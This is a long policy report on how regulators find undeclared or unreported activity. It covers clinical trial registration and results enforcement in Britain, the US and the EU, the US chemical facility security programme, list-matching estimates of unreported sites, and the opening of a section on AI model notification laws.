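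The audit found that 81% of the 581 studies complied, counting those with permission to delay and those that had not started recruiting. 14% did not comply, and 5% never replied. Of the 74 people who gave a reason for not registering, 38% had forgotten, often because the person responsible had left, 31% did not think their study was a clinical trial, although they had applied for approval of it as one, and 14% did not know about the rule. Anyone hiding a trial on purpose would probably have given a similar excuse or not replied, but most of those who did reply were apologetic and willing to register.

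The HRA's emails led researchers to register, or promise to register, at least 70 studies, and raised the share of studies that complied or planned to from 81% to 91%, although the HRA had not designed the emails to enforce anything.

The emails also showed that about 11% of the people contacted had already registered their trials. The search had missed these entries, probably because the researchers had used a different title in the registry. Searching by title alone therefore overstates the number of unregistered trials. A shared reference number in both sets of records would avoid much of this work.

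The HRA now contacts sponsors a year after approval and publishes a list of trials without a registration number, naming the organisation responsible for each. Its *New clinical trial registration report published* shows that the share of trials with no entry and no explanation fell from 10% to 4% in a year. Its *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) shows that this share was still 4% for the 1,346 trials approved in 2024, while 94% had registered or were registering.

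One weakness is that the committee approves the trial first and relies on researchers to register it later. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (2011) proposed making registration a precondition of approval. Researchers could then not forget to register, but registries would also include trials that never take place. In the HRA's audit, 15% of those contacted said their study had never started or had not yet begun recruiting.

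### Threats to stop funding

The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder, requires researchers to register the trials it funds in a British registry or, for global trials, another that the World Health Organization recognises as primary. For trials funded from February 2020, it introduced a process for suspending funding if researchers had not complied within a year of starting. The MRC (2025) reports that compliance rose from 56% before the change to 98% (49 of 50 trials) after it.

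The MRC never had to suspend a grant. Three lead researchers had ignored several reminders, but all three registered their trials once they learned that the MRC was drafting suspension letters. The one remaining trial had finished years before it was audited, so the MRC had no funding left to stop.

Every trial in the audit was already in some public registry, so the threat only moved trials into the registries the MRC wanted and did not uncover hidden ones. The MRC was also sending reminders, which probably account for some of the improvement.

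### When approval creates the entry

Drug regulators can remove the separate step of registering. In the European Union, sponsors (the companies and researchers responsible for drug trials) apply to run a trial through a single online system, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Under the European Medicines Agency's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023), the system publishes a trial once any member state has approved or refused it. Because the entry comes from the application, sponsors cannot forget to register or wait to see the results first. Applications withdrawn before a decision stay unpublished.

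Until June 2024, sponsors could delay publishing some details and documents for up to seven years after a trial ended. The agency's *Faster access to clinical trial information in Europe* reports that the new rules ended these delays. About 4,000 trials were public by then, and the agency expected to add about 500 a month.

Britain had a similar arrangement until January 2021. Its medicines regulator entered most drug trials in the EU register on behalf of sponsors, but lost access after Brexit. A year later, the HRA's *Combined review is here and applicants benefit from automatic registration* announced that newly approved drug trials would be added automatically to a British registry. The process is only partly automatic. The HRA's guidance, *Registering a clinical trial*, explains that the HRA passes on basic information from the application, but the trial does not count as registered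 until the sponsor supplies the remaining details.

Since 28 April 2026, British law has required sponsors of drug trials to register their trials before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. Sponsors who miss this deadline without permission commit an offence, according to Jones Day's *UK clinical trials enter a new regulatory era* (2026). The law also imposes a separate duty to publish results, which has its own record of enforcement.

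The new offence does not apply to trials of surgery, psychological therapy or most medical devices, for which registration remains a condition of ethics approval. Those trials need more attention. In the HRA's audit of 2017 approvals, 82% of device studies and 77% of other trials complied with the registration requirement, compared with 97% of early drug trials in healthy volunteers.

Automatic registration also depends on researchers applying for approval. If someone tests a drug on patients without asking a regulator or an ethics committee, there is no application from which to create an entry. Studies that start from ethics files would also miss the trial, so finding it would take a complaint from a patient or colleague, or a published article.

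## Missing clinical trial results and unused fines

A registry entry shows that a trial exists but not what it found, so a 2007 US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors who fail to do so. FDA (2026) reports that 29.6% of the trials very probably covered by the law had no results on the site. As of July 2026, the agency had recorded no fines.

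### What sponsors must report

The law is section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. It applies to trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that FDA regulates, if the trial has some connection with the United States. It excludes phase 1 trials (the earliest tests of a drug in people) and feasibility studies of devices. In *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* (December 2023), Califf, then FDA commissioner, estimated that the law covers less than 15% of the almost half a million trials registered on the site.

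Sponsors must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, which is slightly later than the journal editors' deadline. They must then submit summary results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors can certify a delay, for instance while they seek approval for the product, or request an extension or a waiver.

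The duty to report results took a decade to come into full effect. The government's rule clarifying and expanding it took effect on 18 January 2017, so the first one-year deadlines under the rule fell in January 2018. Results from trials that ended before the rule took effect need not be reported if the FDA has never approved the product.

### From a reminder to a fine

FDA usually starts by sending the sponsor a preliminary notice, or pre-notice, asking it to check its records and submit whatever is missing. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which it publishes. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts both kinds of notice up to April 2026. The evidence that FDA has imposed no fines comes from its page *ClinicalTrials.gov*, which lists every formal notice and has a column for the penalty.

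| Step | What it involves | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder message | A request to comply voluntarily | More than 2,200 recipients on 30 March 2026 |
| Pre-notice | A warning that FDA will review the trial 30 days after the letter arrives | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Formal notice | A public finding of a violation, with 30 days to correct it | 8 from 2021 to April 2026 |
| Fine | Up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day after the 30 days | None recorded by July 2026 |

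The table lists the amounts in the statute, which the government raises each year for inflation. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting*, a survey of American academic centres, gives a maximum of $14,724 per study per day. At that rate, a sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year past the 30-day deadline would owe up to $5.4 million.

But the daily fine starts only after those 30 days. A sponsor whose results are three years overdue owes nothing under the daily rule if it has never had a formal notice. If FDA sends a notice and the sponsor submits the results within 30 days, FDA can seek at most a single penalty of $10,000 (before inflation adjustments). Sponsors therefore risk the large fine only if they ignore FDA's notice.

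FDA has written to few late sponsors. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom of information request to obtain every pre-notice letter up to April 2021. Only 57 concerned missing results, though almost 3,000 trials had failed to report at the start of that year, roughly 50 for every letter. In Becker's terms, both the chance of a penalty and its likely size were small, so a sponsor lost little by waiting for a letter.

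The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, must also withhold grant money from grantees who don't report. According to Ramachandran and colleagues, it had historically declined to do so on its own initiative. In 2022 government auditors found that more than half of the NIH trials they evaluated broke the reporting rules, as UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, notes in a paper on enforcement. NIH has since sent grantees more than 300 letters about possible violations. Britain's Medical Research Council took a similar approach and found that drafting suspension letters was enough, but it had set a clear date for stopping the money.

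FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution. Publicly traded companies may have to tell investors about a formal notice, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' commentary *Clinicaltrials.gov* (2025), so even a notice without a fine may harm them.

### Acceleron's overdue trial

Acceleron Pharma, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first sponsor to receive a formal notice. It had tested the drug dalantercept, combined with an existing drug, on patients with advanced kidney cancer. It ended the trial in 2017 and never posted the results on ClinicalTrials.gov.

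FDA sent Acceleron a pre-notice on 20 July 2020. It asked the company to review its records and submit the results promptly, and warned that it would look at the trial again after 30 days. The results were still missing on 27 April 2021, when FDA sent the *Notice of Noncompliance Issued Pursuant to 42 U.S.C. 282(j)(5)(C)(ii)* (2021), which set out both penalties and gave the company 30 days to submit them.

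Acceleron submitted the results the following day. The company called the omission a "clerical oversight", according to *Acceleron, under threat of fines, reports out a negative study* (Oakes, 2021). The results were negative, but Acceleron had already given the data to FDA and published them in the journal *Cancer* in 2019. In December 2021 FDA sent a two-sentence letter saying that the company appeared to have dealt with the problem (FDA, 2021).

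A company that can post its results in a day could presumably have done so after the first letter, the pre-notice, which FDA sent privately. The formal notice was public, and NIH added a violation label to the trial's entry. The notice also set a date for the daily fine. Either the publicity or the fine date could explain the speed of the response, and this case alone doesn't show which did.

The notice may have prompted other sponsors to report too. Nicholas DeVito, an Oxford researcher who tracks trial reporting, told Oakes that Acceleron had also corrected the data for a second trial within the month, and that reporting across all sponsors had risen over the previous few weeks. That period is too short to show whether the rise lasted.

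### How recipients respond

Most sponsors report their results after receiving a pre-notice. By August 2021, more than 90% of the 57 recipients in the freedom of information files had submitted their missing results, taking a median of about three weeks. Califf gives a similar figure for a larger group, with over 90% of more than 100 pre-notices leading to a correction by December 2023.

There was no comparison group of late sponsors who received no letter, so some of these results might have appeared anyway. That is unlikely to explain much of the response, because the trials were already past their deadlines and a median of three weeks is unlikely to be a coincidence. FDA staff also check each case by hand before writing, so each letter concerns a named trial that the agency has reviewed. Sponsors with weaker cases, such as defunct companies, may be less common among recipients than among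 late sponsors generally.

Formal notices have led most of those who ignored the first letter to report their results. The first three recipients all reported within a month. By July 2026 FDA had sent response letters, like the one that closed Acceleron's case, in six of the eight cases on its list.

The process can still be very slow. The FADOI Foundation finished collecting data on its trial's main outcome in December 2019, so the results were due a year later. FDA first wrote to the foundation in September 2023. The results had still not arrived after what the agency called "extensive" correspondence, and it issued a formal notice in December 2024. Its response letter is dated September 2025, nearly five years after the original deadline.

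This record is good evidence that a specific letter from a regulator can produce compliance without a fine. It is weaker evidence that a regulator does not need the power to fine, because every pre-notice mentioned possible penalties. It also does not show how sponsors would behave if FDA sent thousands of notices and sponsors learned from one another that nobody ever pays a fine.

### How many results are missing, and why

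In May 2021 DeVito said that around 70% of covered trials had reported results at some point and fewer than 40% had met the one-year deadline, and he saw no sign of improvement. By October 2023, 15,095 of 19,429 trials (77.7%) complied with the reporting rules, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, which took its figures from the Oxford group's website. FDA's 2026 figure implies that about 70% had submitted results.

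The apparent fall after 2023 may not be real, because the two counts use different lists of trials. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* also points out that FDA did not disclose the period it examined or the split between drugs and devices. Still, the figures consistently show that between a fifth and a third of covered trials have lacked results since 2021.

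Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in 2026, blamed missing results on companies that suppress bad news to protect their share price. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think this explains only a limited number of cases. In their experience, results go missing because staff leave, nobody knows whose job it is to report, or the sponsor no longer exists. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that many researchers think about publishing in a journal and forget, or have never heard of, the separate duty to report results to the registry.

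The pattern of compliance fits the lawyers' account better. *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which Tidmarsh wrote as head of FDA's drug centre, reports that large companies are generally better at reporting than academic medical centres. If share prices were the main reason for silence, the large companies should do worse. Large companies have whole departments for regulatory paperwork, which hospital researchers usually lack. Still, only 43.2% of 3,951 industry trials complied fully, according to figures that Ramachandran and colleagues cite.

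Some results are surely suppressed as well. DeVito notes that missing results are more likely to be negative than positive, so their absence can mislead doctors whatever the cause.

### Anyone can count the overdue trials

The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford set up the TrialsTracker website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The site lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late, ranks the sponsors, and keeps a running total of the fines the US government could have imposed. It was still publishing new data in November 2026.

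A small university team can do this because the sponsor has already declared the trial. The registry entry gives a completion date, and if the results section is still empty a year later, the sponsor may have broken the law. Nobody could build a similar website for unregistered trials, because they have no entries to check. Finding them requires an outside list, such as the ethics committee files that Speich and colleagues used.

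FDA's letters show the same imbalance. The law requires trials to be registered and their results reported, yet only one of the 58 pre-notices that FDA sent up to April 2021 was about a missing registration. Unregistered trials may also be rarer than unreported ones, since journals and ethics committees require registration. But FDA could look for them, because its staff already consult confidential applications to test new products and could compare those with the register.

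Finding violations takes some work even when trials are registered. Whether the law covers a trial can depend on facts that the public entry does not make clear, and FDA (2024) states that no algorithm can reliably sort covered trials from the rest. The TrialsTracker may therefore flag a few sponsors wrongly, and FDA has to read files before it accuses anyone. Between 2017 and October 2023, the agency carried out more than 430 inspections that included a check on reporting and found few violations. Inspections and outside complaints together led to fewer than 5% of its pre-notices. It found most late sponsors by analysing the registry and its own data.

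Missing results are chiefly an enforcement problem. The FDA knew of thousands of trials whose results appeared to be overdue, but wrote to only a small fraction of the sponsors.

### Why FDA declined to fine

In February 2023 UAEM's North American branch petitioned FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year until compliance improved, fine sponsors who ignored formal notices, reorder its priorities, and publish a list of pre-notices. Christopher Morten, one of the three who had obtained the earlier letters, helped represent the branch.

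FDA granted the last request. On 4 December 2023 it published every pre-notice it had sent and promised to add new ones each quarter. Sponsors are now publicly named at an earlier stage than Acceleron was. The agency also agreed to consider the proposed priorities if it revised its guidance, but refused to set a minimum number of letters or commit to fines. It sent 39 pre-notices in 2023, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024), less than a sixth of the number requested in the petition.

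FDA gave reasons for its caution about fines. It must prove the violation, which means gathering evidence and choosing witnesses before it files a case. The sponsor has a right to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and can then appeal to a board in the health department and after that to a federal court. FDA prefers voluntary compliance, which it says its letters already achieve. Staff who prepare a case also have less time to review inspections of clinical research. FDA added that the courts leave enforcement decisions to the agency.

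Fines have probably become harder to impose since then. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the US securities regulator must seek civil penalties for fraud in federal court rather than before its own in-house judges. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that the same limit could apply to the FDA, which might make it less willing to pursue a fine.

These are reasonable arguments against fining a sponsor who is about to comply. They are less persuasive as a defence of sending so few letters, which require no judge, witness or hearing. Although checking each trial by hand takes time, the agency regards pre-notices as very effective, and fining one sponsor who ignored a formal notice would make later letters more credible.

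On 30 March 2026, FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The number of recipients was nearly ten times the number of pre-notices FDA had sent in 13 years. The messages covered trials that appeared to lack results and some whose results had not passed the National Library of Medicine's quality review. Because FDA asked only for voluntary compliance, it did not first have to determine that each recipient had broken the law.

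A mass reminder could work well on people who have forgotten, as the British Health Research Authority's emails did for registration. It may have less effect on a sponsor who knows the rule and has decided to wait. FDA can still send those sponsors formal notices. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that the agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

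### Europe's newer register

The European Union imposes a similar duty and has an even shorter record of enforcing it. Under rules that began to apply in 2022, sponsors of drug trials must post results in the EU's trials system within 12 months after a trial ends, or within six months if the trial involved children. They must also post a summary for laypeople.

The first study of compliance covered 234 trials whose results were due. According to a letter from 20 health groups to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), 116 of the trials (just under half) had been reported in full and on time, 20 had been reported late, and 98 had not been fully reported (Health Action International, 2026). Of those 98, 47 had no scientific results posted, four lacked only the lay summary, and 47 had a posted document that omitted the number of participants or the results for a main outcome. Some of these documents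 stated that nobody had analysed the data yet.

EMA runs the system but cannot punish sponsors, because national governments supervise trials. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* describes an earlier survey that found laws on reporting results in seven countries, three of which had yet to set a penalty. Most of the others had maximum fines of €25,000 to €50,000, and Belgium allowed up to €250,000. Unlike the American daily fine, these fines cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however long the sponsor delays. Citeline, which sells compliance services, says in *CTIS results in the spotlight* that no sponsor has yet faced a sanction for failing to report in the new system.

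European regulators have had some success with reminders. Six of the seven countries with such laws were contacting late sponsors, using lists that EMA drew up from an older register, and reporting improved. EMA is now doing something similar with the new register. Its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), sent 17 days after the health groups' letter, said that EMA had added email notifications to the alerts inside the system and given national regulators a tool to track late results in their own countries. By the end of 2026, EMA's quarterly reports are also due to include the number of trials with results available.

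In *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*, the campaign group TranspariMED welcomed the speed of this response but identified two gaps. The public still cannot see which sponsors and countries are behind on reporting results, and nobody systematically checks what sponsors upload. The American library does check, at a cost of up to $14.5 million a year.

Without such a check, the planned count could be misleading. Of the 234 trials in the study, 187 (80%) had some scientific results document in the system, but only 140 (60%) had one with the participant numbers and main outcomes. If a sponsor uploads an empty report, its trial drops off a list of missing results, and nobody will notice unless they open the file.

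## US chemical plants that never reported to the security regulator

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were US rules meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the sites that held them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the programme from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire. DHS relied on companies to report their own facilities, and some never did. In 2013 it compared its files with those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which collects reports on some of the same chemicals to prevent accidents. More than 1,000 facilities missing from DHS's files then had to submit reports.

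### From first report to inspection

DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold for each. A site had to report if it held 10,000 pounds of butane, which is flammable, or 15 pounds of oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. The thresholds applied to what a site had in stock, rather than to a year's activity as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they also covered warehouses, food factories and universities.

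Any site holding a chemical at or above a threshold quantity had to report its location, chemicals and quantities on an online form called a Top-Screen. DHS used the form to rank the site's risk. High-risk sites had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering matters such as fencing, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors visited before DHS approved the plan and were supposed to return later to check that the company had carried it out.

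The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed CFATS several times. According to its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), about 37,000 facilities had filed by then, and DHS classed about 2,900 of them as high-risk. The others generally had to do little more than fill in the form. A company that expected a high ranking had more reason not to report, since it might have to pay for alarms, fences and background checks.

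About 88% of the forms arrived in the programme's first three years. DHS officials believed that most facilities covered by the rules had filed. They acknowledged that some had not, but they did not know how many.

Some sites had no duty to file because the law exempted public water systems, wastewater plants and military sites, among others. According to HSToday, GAO found that at least 1,600 water and wastewater facilities held hazardous chemicals in threshold quantities.

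### The West Fertilizer Company

On 17 April 2013, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at the West Fertilizer Company's storage site in West, Texas. According to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014), the explosion killed at least 14 people, injured more than 200 and severely damaged or destroyed nearly 200 homes. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser, but it becomes an explosive when mixed with fuel oil. A terrorist used that mixture to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

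In 2012 the company told other authorities that it held 270 tons of ammonium nitrate and 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*. The nitrate report went to Texas under a law that helps local emergency services prepare for accidents, and states did not have to share such reports with federal agencies. The company had filed nothing with DHS, whose threshold for ammonium nitrate fertiliser was one US ton.

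Representative Bennie Thompson said the company was "willfully off the grid" and that DHS had not known the plant existed, according to Processing Magazine's *Texas fertilizer plant failed to report ammonium nitrate amounts*. The accusation of wilfulness is doubtful, because a company trying to hide its ammonium nitrate would hardly have told the state how much it had. Its managers may not have known about the separate security rule.

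The company may not have had to report the nitrate. DHS listed this fertiliser because thieves might take it, and for theft risks it counted only chemicals in transport packaging, such as bags, tanks or rail cars. DHS did not visit the site after the explosion and never established how the company had stored its nitrate. The company more likely had to report its anhydrous ammonia, because DHS regulated that chemical for the toxic cloud it can form, and the packaging rule did not apply to that kind of risk.

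Filing might not have prevented the disaster either, because CFATS dealt with theft and attack, and the main federal rules on preventing chemical accidents did not cover ammonium nitrate.

### Comparing lists with other agencies

After the explosion, DHS obtained data from Texas, compared them with its own register and wrote to 106 facilities that might have failed to report. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria. In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve how they shared information on chemical sites.

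The comparison with EPA's database was much larger. DHS notified about 3,300 facilities that year, with these results:

| Result | Facilities |
|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 |
| Said the rules did not apply to them | 361 |
| Did not file for other reasons, mostly because the site had closed or changed hands | 374 |
| Had to file | 1,056 |

Nearly half of the letters went to facilities already on the register. The two agencies recorded sites in different formats, so staff had to compare spreadsheets by hand. A company may also use different names or addresses in its reports, or draw the boundary of its site differently.

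Even so, the letters worked well on the facilities they reached. Only 61 failed to respond, and almost a third of those contacted were required to file. DHS classed 24 of the 1,056 new facilities (2.3%) as high-risk, compared with about 8% of all those that had filed by 2015. It was still assessing another 44, which would have raised the share to 6.4% if all had proved high-risk. Most of the missing facilities were apparently ordinary businesses that had overlooked the rule. But the letters could not have reached a company that had also hidden its chemicals from EPA.

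DHS officials saw the small number of high-risk sites as a reason to reconsider whether such comparisons were worth the effort. They had also asked all 50 states for lists of chemical facilities, but only 14 supplied them. Some of the others said the information was already public, some refused to share it and some did not reply. California later provided a list of more than 46,000 facilities, longer than DHS's entire national register.

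GAO also checked customs records and found about 100 facilities that had not filed with DHS but had imported or exported a form of ammonium nitrate that might have been reportable. The records did not give the exact composition of the shipments, so GAO could not tell whether any of these facilities had broken the rules.

Whistleblower tips produced few leads. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016), DHS received 105 reports in the first ten months of a new whistleblower process, of which 97 had nothing to do with the programme and 8 concerned possible violations.

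### Estimating the sites missing from both lists

Comparing two lists shows which sites appear only on the second, and can also give an estimate of how many are on neither. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a register holds 400 sites, another agency's list holds 300, and 240 sites appear on both. The register therefore includes 240 of the 300 sites on the other list, or 80%. If it includes the same share of all sites, its 400 entries are 80% of the total, which must be 500. The general formula is

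estimated total = (sites on list A × sites on list B) ÷ sites on both.

Here that is 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500, which divides up as follows:

| | On the other list | Not on the other list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Not registered | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

If all these sites were required to register, about 100 are undeclared. The authority can write to 60 of them straight away because their names are on the other list, but it has no names for the remaining 40.

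The estimate assumes that a site's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. Deliberate hiding breaks this assumption, because an owner who hides a site from one agency will probably hide it from the other. If another 50 sites have stayed off both lists on purpose, the three counts are still 400, 300 and 240 and the estimate is still 500, but the true total is 550. There are then 150 undeclared sites instead of 100, and 90 of them are on neither list. The estimate is too low whenever sites missing from one list are more likely than others to be missing from the second.

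Clerical mistakes instead raise the estimate. If staff fail to recognise 40 of the 240 sites that appear on both lists because their names are spelled differently, they count an overlap of 200 and estimate a total of 600, which doubles the apparent number of undeclared sites to 200. DHS's comparison with EPA data had many missed matches of this kind, so an estimate based on the first results would have been far too high.

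The formula also works only if both lists cover sites with the same duty to report. For Alabama, GAO found 71 facilities with ammonium nitrate on DHS's register and 57 on the state's list, with 37 on both. The formula gives a total of about 109, which is 18 more than the 91 facilities on the two lists. Those 18, and the 20 that had reported only to the state, did not necessarily break the rules, because a facility could lawfully appear on one list, both or neither. The state's threshold was generally 10,000 pounds, however the owner stored the nitrate, and the state exempted fertiliser that retailers held for sale to their final customers.

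A second list is most useful for finding unreported plants if they cannot easily stay off it. Suppliers' sales records are a good example, because a plant that reports to no regulator still has to buy its chemicals. By 2015 DHS had hired a contractor to test whether supply-chain data could be used to find facilities that had not reported.

### Mistakes in the forms that companies did file

GAO also checked whether the reports were correct. It randomly sampled 475 of the 36,811 facilities that had filed between 2007 and early January 2015, and 91 of those sampled had reported toxic chemicals above the threshold. Each of the 91 had to state its "distance of concern", the distance within which a toxic cloud could kill or seriously injure people. DHS used this distance to estimate how many people an attack might kill.

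GAO recalculated the distance for all 91 with the online tool that DHS had told companies to use, entering the chemicals, quantities and terrain that each had reported. This tested only whether the distance matched the company's other answers, since GAO did not measure what was in the tanks. GAO then estimated the totals for all facilities on the register:

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
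|---|---|---|
| Facilities with a toxic chemical above the threshold | 7,749 | 6,409 to 9,092 |
| Those that misreported the distance | 4,173 | 2,798 to 5,822 |
| Those that reported too short a distance | 2,384 | 1,213 to 4,129 |
| High-risk facilities that DHS may have ranked wrongly as a result | 85 | 2 to 543 |

GAO says in its summary that more than 2,700 of an estimated 6,400 facilities, or 44%, misreported the distance. Those figures come from the low ends of the ranges, and the central estimates imply about 54%.

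Some errors were large. One facility with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia reported a distance of 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4 miles. Because area grows with the square of distance, the danger zone was at least seven times as large as the company's answer implied.

Many of these mistakes were probably honest. EPA let companies reduce the distance if they had barriers such as dikes and enclosures, while DHS told them to ignore such barriers because it was planning for a deliberate attack. A company that copied its EPA figure could therefore report too short a distance to DHS. More than 40% of the errors made the site look more dangerous than it was, which a company trying to avoid regulation would not do.

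DHS checked the distance only for facilities it had already ranked as high-risk. If a company understated its distance, DHS might give the facility a low ranking and so never check the figure. The number of facilities whose rankings were affected is very uncertain, because the estimate of 85 rests on one facility in the sample. DHS stressed that the number might be as low as two, but GAO replied that it could be as high as 543.

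DHS agreed to redesign the form to calculate the distance automatically. By the time GAO published *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), DHS had also introduced a quality review of companies' figures.

### Orders before fines

Under the regulations in force in 2015, DHS had to order a facility to comply before it could fine it for a violation. If the facility disobeyed the order, DHS could fine it up to $25,000 a day, order it to shut down, or both. A company that had never filed therefore risked little by waiting for that first order, much like a clinical trial sponsor with overdue results.

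By April 2015, DHS had done 83 inspections to check whether high-risk facilities were following their approved plans. GAO examined 69 of them and found that 34 facilities had missed the deadline for at least one security measure. Inspectors recommended enforcement action against only one, but their superiors decided to work with that facility instead. As of May 2015, DHS had issued no orders over violations found in these inspections. It gave the 34 facilities extensions of three weeks to a year, and said that cooperation had been more productive than penalties.

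Cooperating with a company that was late in installing an alarm may have been sensible. But GAO found that DHS had no written procedure for tracking such cases or deciding how much extra time to allow, so a facility could remain vulnerable for months.

### The programme's expiry in 2023

CFATS depended on Congress to renew its authority. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but opposition in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill on 26 July 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The authority expired on 28 July. Senator Rand Paul had complained of the programme's burden, and other members had doubts about its effectiveness, cost and overlap with other federal rules (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

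The duty to report ended when the programme's legal authority ended. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, was running the programme by then. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* states that the agency can no longer require facilities to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, and that it will not perform inspections.

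The programme had not resumed by September 2026, when GAO published *Chemical Security*. When the programme ended, CISA had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk. CISA now has no means of collecting the information it needs to identify such sites, so it cannot track new plants or old ones that take on more dangerous chemicals. It also does not keep the old inspection and enforcement data in a form that GAO could readily review, which makes it hard to establish how often the programme used penalties in its later years.

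CISA still offers voluntary help to chemical companies, but it has cut back most on-site security assessments. Active staff in its two main chemical security divisions fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later.

Companies have also lost checks against the government's terrorist watchlist, which they cannot run themselves. CFATS had checked about 500,000 people with access to chemical sites and found 13 on the list. GAO recommended that CISA offer these checks voluntarily, but DHS rejected the recommendation.

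## AI notification laws and the penalties behind them

The first American duty to report AI models lasted even less time than the chemical security programme. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. When a developer rented its computers, officials could have compared its report with the one from the cluster's owner. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He didn't need a vote in Congress because the duty came from a presidential order.

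Developers now owe reports mainly to the European Union and California, and from January 2027 they will owe them to New York as well.

### The European Union's two-week deadline

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made them.

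The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days and the American one of 10^26 in about 290.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the act, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, part of the act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the second date is there because developers plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance. If a company reserves enough chips in March for a run that will pass 10^25 in September, its two weeks probably start in March. Under the registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues, it could wait until just before public release.

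The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. In it, the developer may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

The European Commission can add a model to that list itself if it learns of one that nobody notified. According to its guidance, it can also add a model below the threshold, for instance because of the model's number of users or access to tools. A panel of scientists can alert it to candidates. These routes do not depend on the developer's declaration, but they require someone outside the company to notice the model, which is much easier once the public can use it.

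The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force. The law made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It did not change the two-week deadline.

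The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access as the company's own staff have to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also make the company switch off its logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. These powers suit an investigation of a model that officials already know about. They do not let officials enter the company's buildings.

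The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission is therefore unlikely to use this power over a missing form alone.

The maximum fine under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. The fine applies only to intentional or negligent infringements, and the company can respond before the Commission decides. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

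### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

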